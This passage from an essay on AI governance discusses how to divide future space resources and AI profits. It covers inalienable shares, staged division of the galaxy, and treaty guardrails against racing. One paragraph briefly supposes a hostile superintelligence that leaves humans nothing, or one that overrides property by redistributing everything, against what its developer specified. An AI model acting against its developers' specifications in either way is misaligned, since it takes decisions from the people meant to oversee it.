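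Anyone who wants a share to discourage racing has a more immediate worry. If people expect their present wealth to buy galaxies later, they have a reason to grab as much as they can before the division and to fight safety rules that might delay their gains. The supplement recognises a similar danger in dividing space by bargaining power.

Today's inequality might not become permanent even if people could sell their shares. *Dos Capital* lists the conditions for inequality to grow without limit. Among other things, AI would have to replace all human labour, people would have to remain the main owners of capital, and governments would have to respect property claims of any size indefinitely while redistributing little. The last condition looks doubtful. Many people defend inequality because it rewards work or because they hope to become rich themselves, and neither reason would hold if nobody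 could earn a living by working.

Superintelligence might also end property ownership. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people who believe OpenAI shares will one day buy galaxies lack imagination. A commenter on the post replies that the outcome depends on the AI. If it is hostile, nobody gets anything, and if it is devoted to the good of humanity, it may redistribute everything. But if it does roughly what its developer specified, as today's systems do, property could well survive. That possibility seems a good enough reason to plan for property surviving, though not to count on it.

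### Shares that nobody can sell

The epilogue's critic would make the claims inalienable, so their owners could not sell them, lease them out for a thousand years or borrow against them. Americans already cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits, and almost every country bans the sale of kidneys.

The same rule would make sense for a national share of AI profits. In 2014 Chad borrowed more than $1 billion from the trading company Glencore against future oil deliveries, and it had to renegotiate after oil prices fell. A government in trouble could pledge fifty years of its AI share and leave its successors with nothing to lose by breaking the treaty. A frontier state would then be paying for cooperation it could no longer count on, so it has its own reason to forbid such loans.

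The case for banning sales is weaker for individuals. A ban stops trades that would leave both sides better off, such as swapping a distant galaxy for something a person can use now. Some resources might also lie idle, although the critic expects nearly everyone to find a use for them, if only by having machines mine them and send the output home. Rich people would look for ways around the ban, perhaps by paying an owner to promise to use a galaxy as they wished. Forethought points out that even if the resources couldn't be traded, people might still trade political influence over how they are used. Most democracies ban the sale of votes, but American voters may in effect swap them, and legislators do so all the time.

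A waiting period is a compromise. It might have helped the Russians who sold in a hurry because they needed cash, but it would not help people who still misjudged what they owned when the period ended.

### Leaving most of space for later

An equal division is equal only among the people alive when it happens. If one person leaves 2.4 galaxies to a single child and another leaves the same to six, their heirs start out unequal. Shares are also hard to assign permanently to states, because states form and dissolve. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, and some of the original members, such as Yugoslavia, no longer exist.

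The critic therefore suggests at first dividing only what lies within 1,000 light-years of Earth. A later competition or civic process would assign the next 1,000 light-years, and so on outwards. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so the first round would cover only a tiny part of it. If that round went badly, people could change the rules before the next one.

Others have pointed out that if each round divided resources by headcount, people could claim more by copying themselves or raising huge numbers of loyal descendants. The critic would count all copies of a person as one claimant, which brings back the problem of deciding when two copies have become two people.

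A harder problem is that whoever did well in the first round could use those resources to win the second, or to influence the rules. Somebody would also have to guard the unassigned part of space for thousands of years against whichever country had the fastest ships. If a plan reserved 90% of space for later and the guards failed, the strongest would take that 90%. Staged division therefore needs at least as much enforcement as permanent division.

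### Agreeing now or waiting

The case for waiting is that people have often been wrong about morality. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* points out that for much of history people owned slaves, beat children and oppressed women. We are probably making equally serious errors without noticing, and if we settle space now, we could spread them across the universe with no way to undo it. A treaty signed in 2030 would divide things its negotiators barely understood, for the benefit of people and perhaps digital minds who had no part in writing it.

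But waiting is risky, since a country that has already pulled ahead in AI has little reason to offer others a share. An agreement made now in ignorance should therefore be compared with whatever the eventual winner would choose, rather than with a wise agreement made later.

Forethought suggests guardrails that would keep some of the benefit of agreeing early, such as capping how much anyone can commit, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The proposal concerns individuals, but the cap also works well in Forethought's example of two powers racing for 10,000 units. Suppose they agree now to split only 1,000 units equally, and the winner of the race takes the other 9,000. The loser then gets 500 units instead of 1, and the winner gets 9,500. At even odds, this arrangement is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 for an unrestricted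 race and 5,000 for an equal split of everything. Measured in orders of magnitude, committing a tenth of the resources captures nearly four-fifths of the gain from committing them all.

The cap would make losing the race much less terrible, which may be enough to persuade a frightened government to take fewer risks, provided it trusts the winner to hand over the 500 units. The race would still continue, since 9,000 units are worth having.

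A second guardrail is a test that people must pass before making a deal, to show that they understand what they are giving up. For states, it might be better to pay for independent advisers, because a finance ministry with a dozen economists should not have to negotiate alone with the US government over what shares could be worth over the next century.

A clause in the treaty could also void ill-conceived terms. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by serious mistake, though only in extreme cases. Forethought would allow broader grounds, and suggests that the parties could name a future AI model to judge whether the original deal was reasonable given what they could have known. The model would have to distinguish mistakes from reasonable choices that a party later regrets, such as buying insurance for a house that never burns down.

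Such a clause could easily undo a national share. In 2045 the United States might argue that its promise of half a percent to Brazil was void because nobody in 2030 had understood how large AI profits would become. But Brazil would have accepted a percentage precisely because nobody knew that. The treaty should rule out this argument, while still allowing a judge to release a government from a deal in which it gave up its share during a debt crisis, without advice, for a fraction of what the share was plainly worth.
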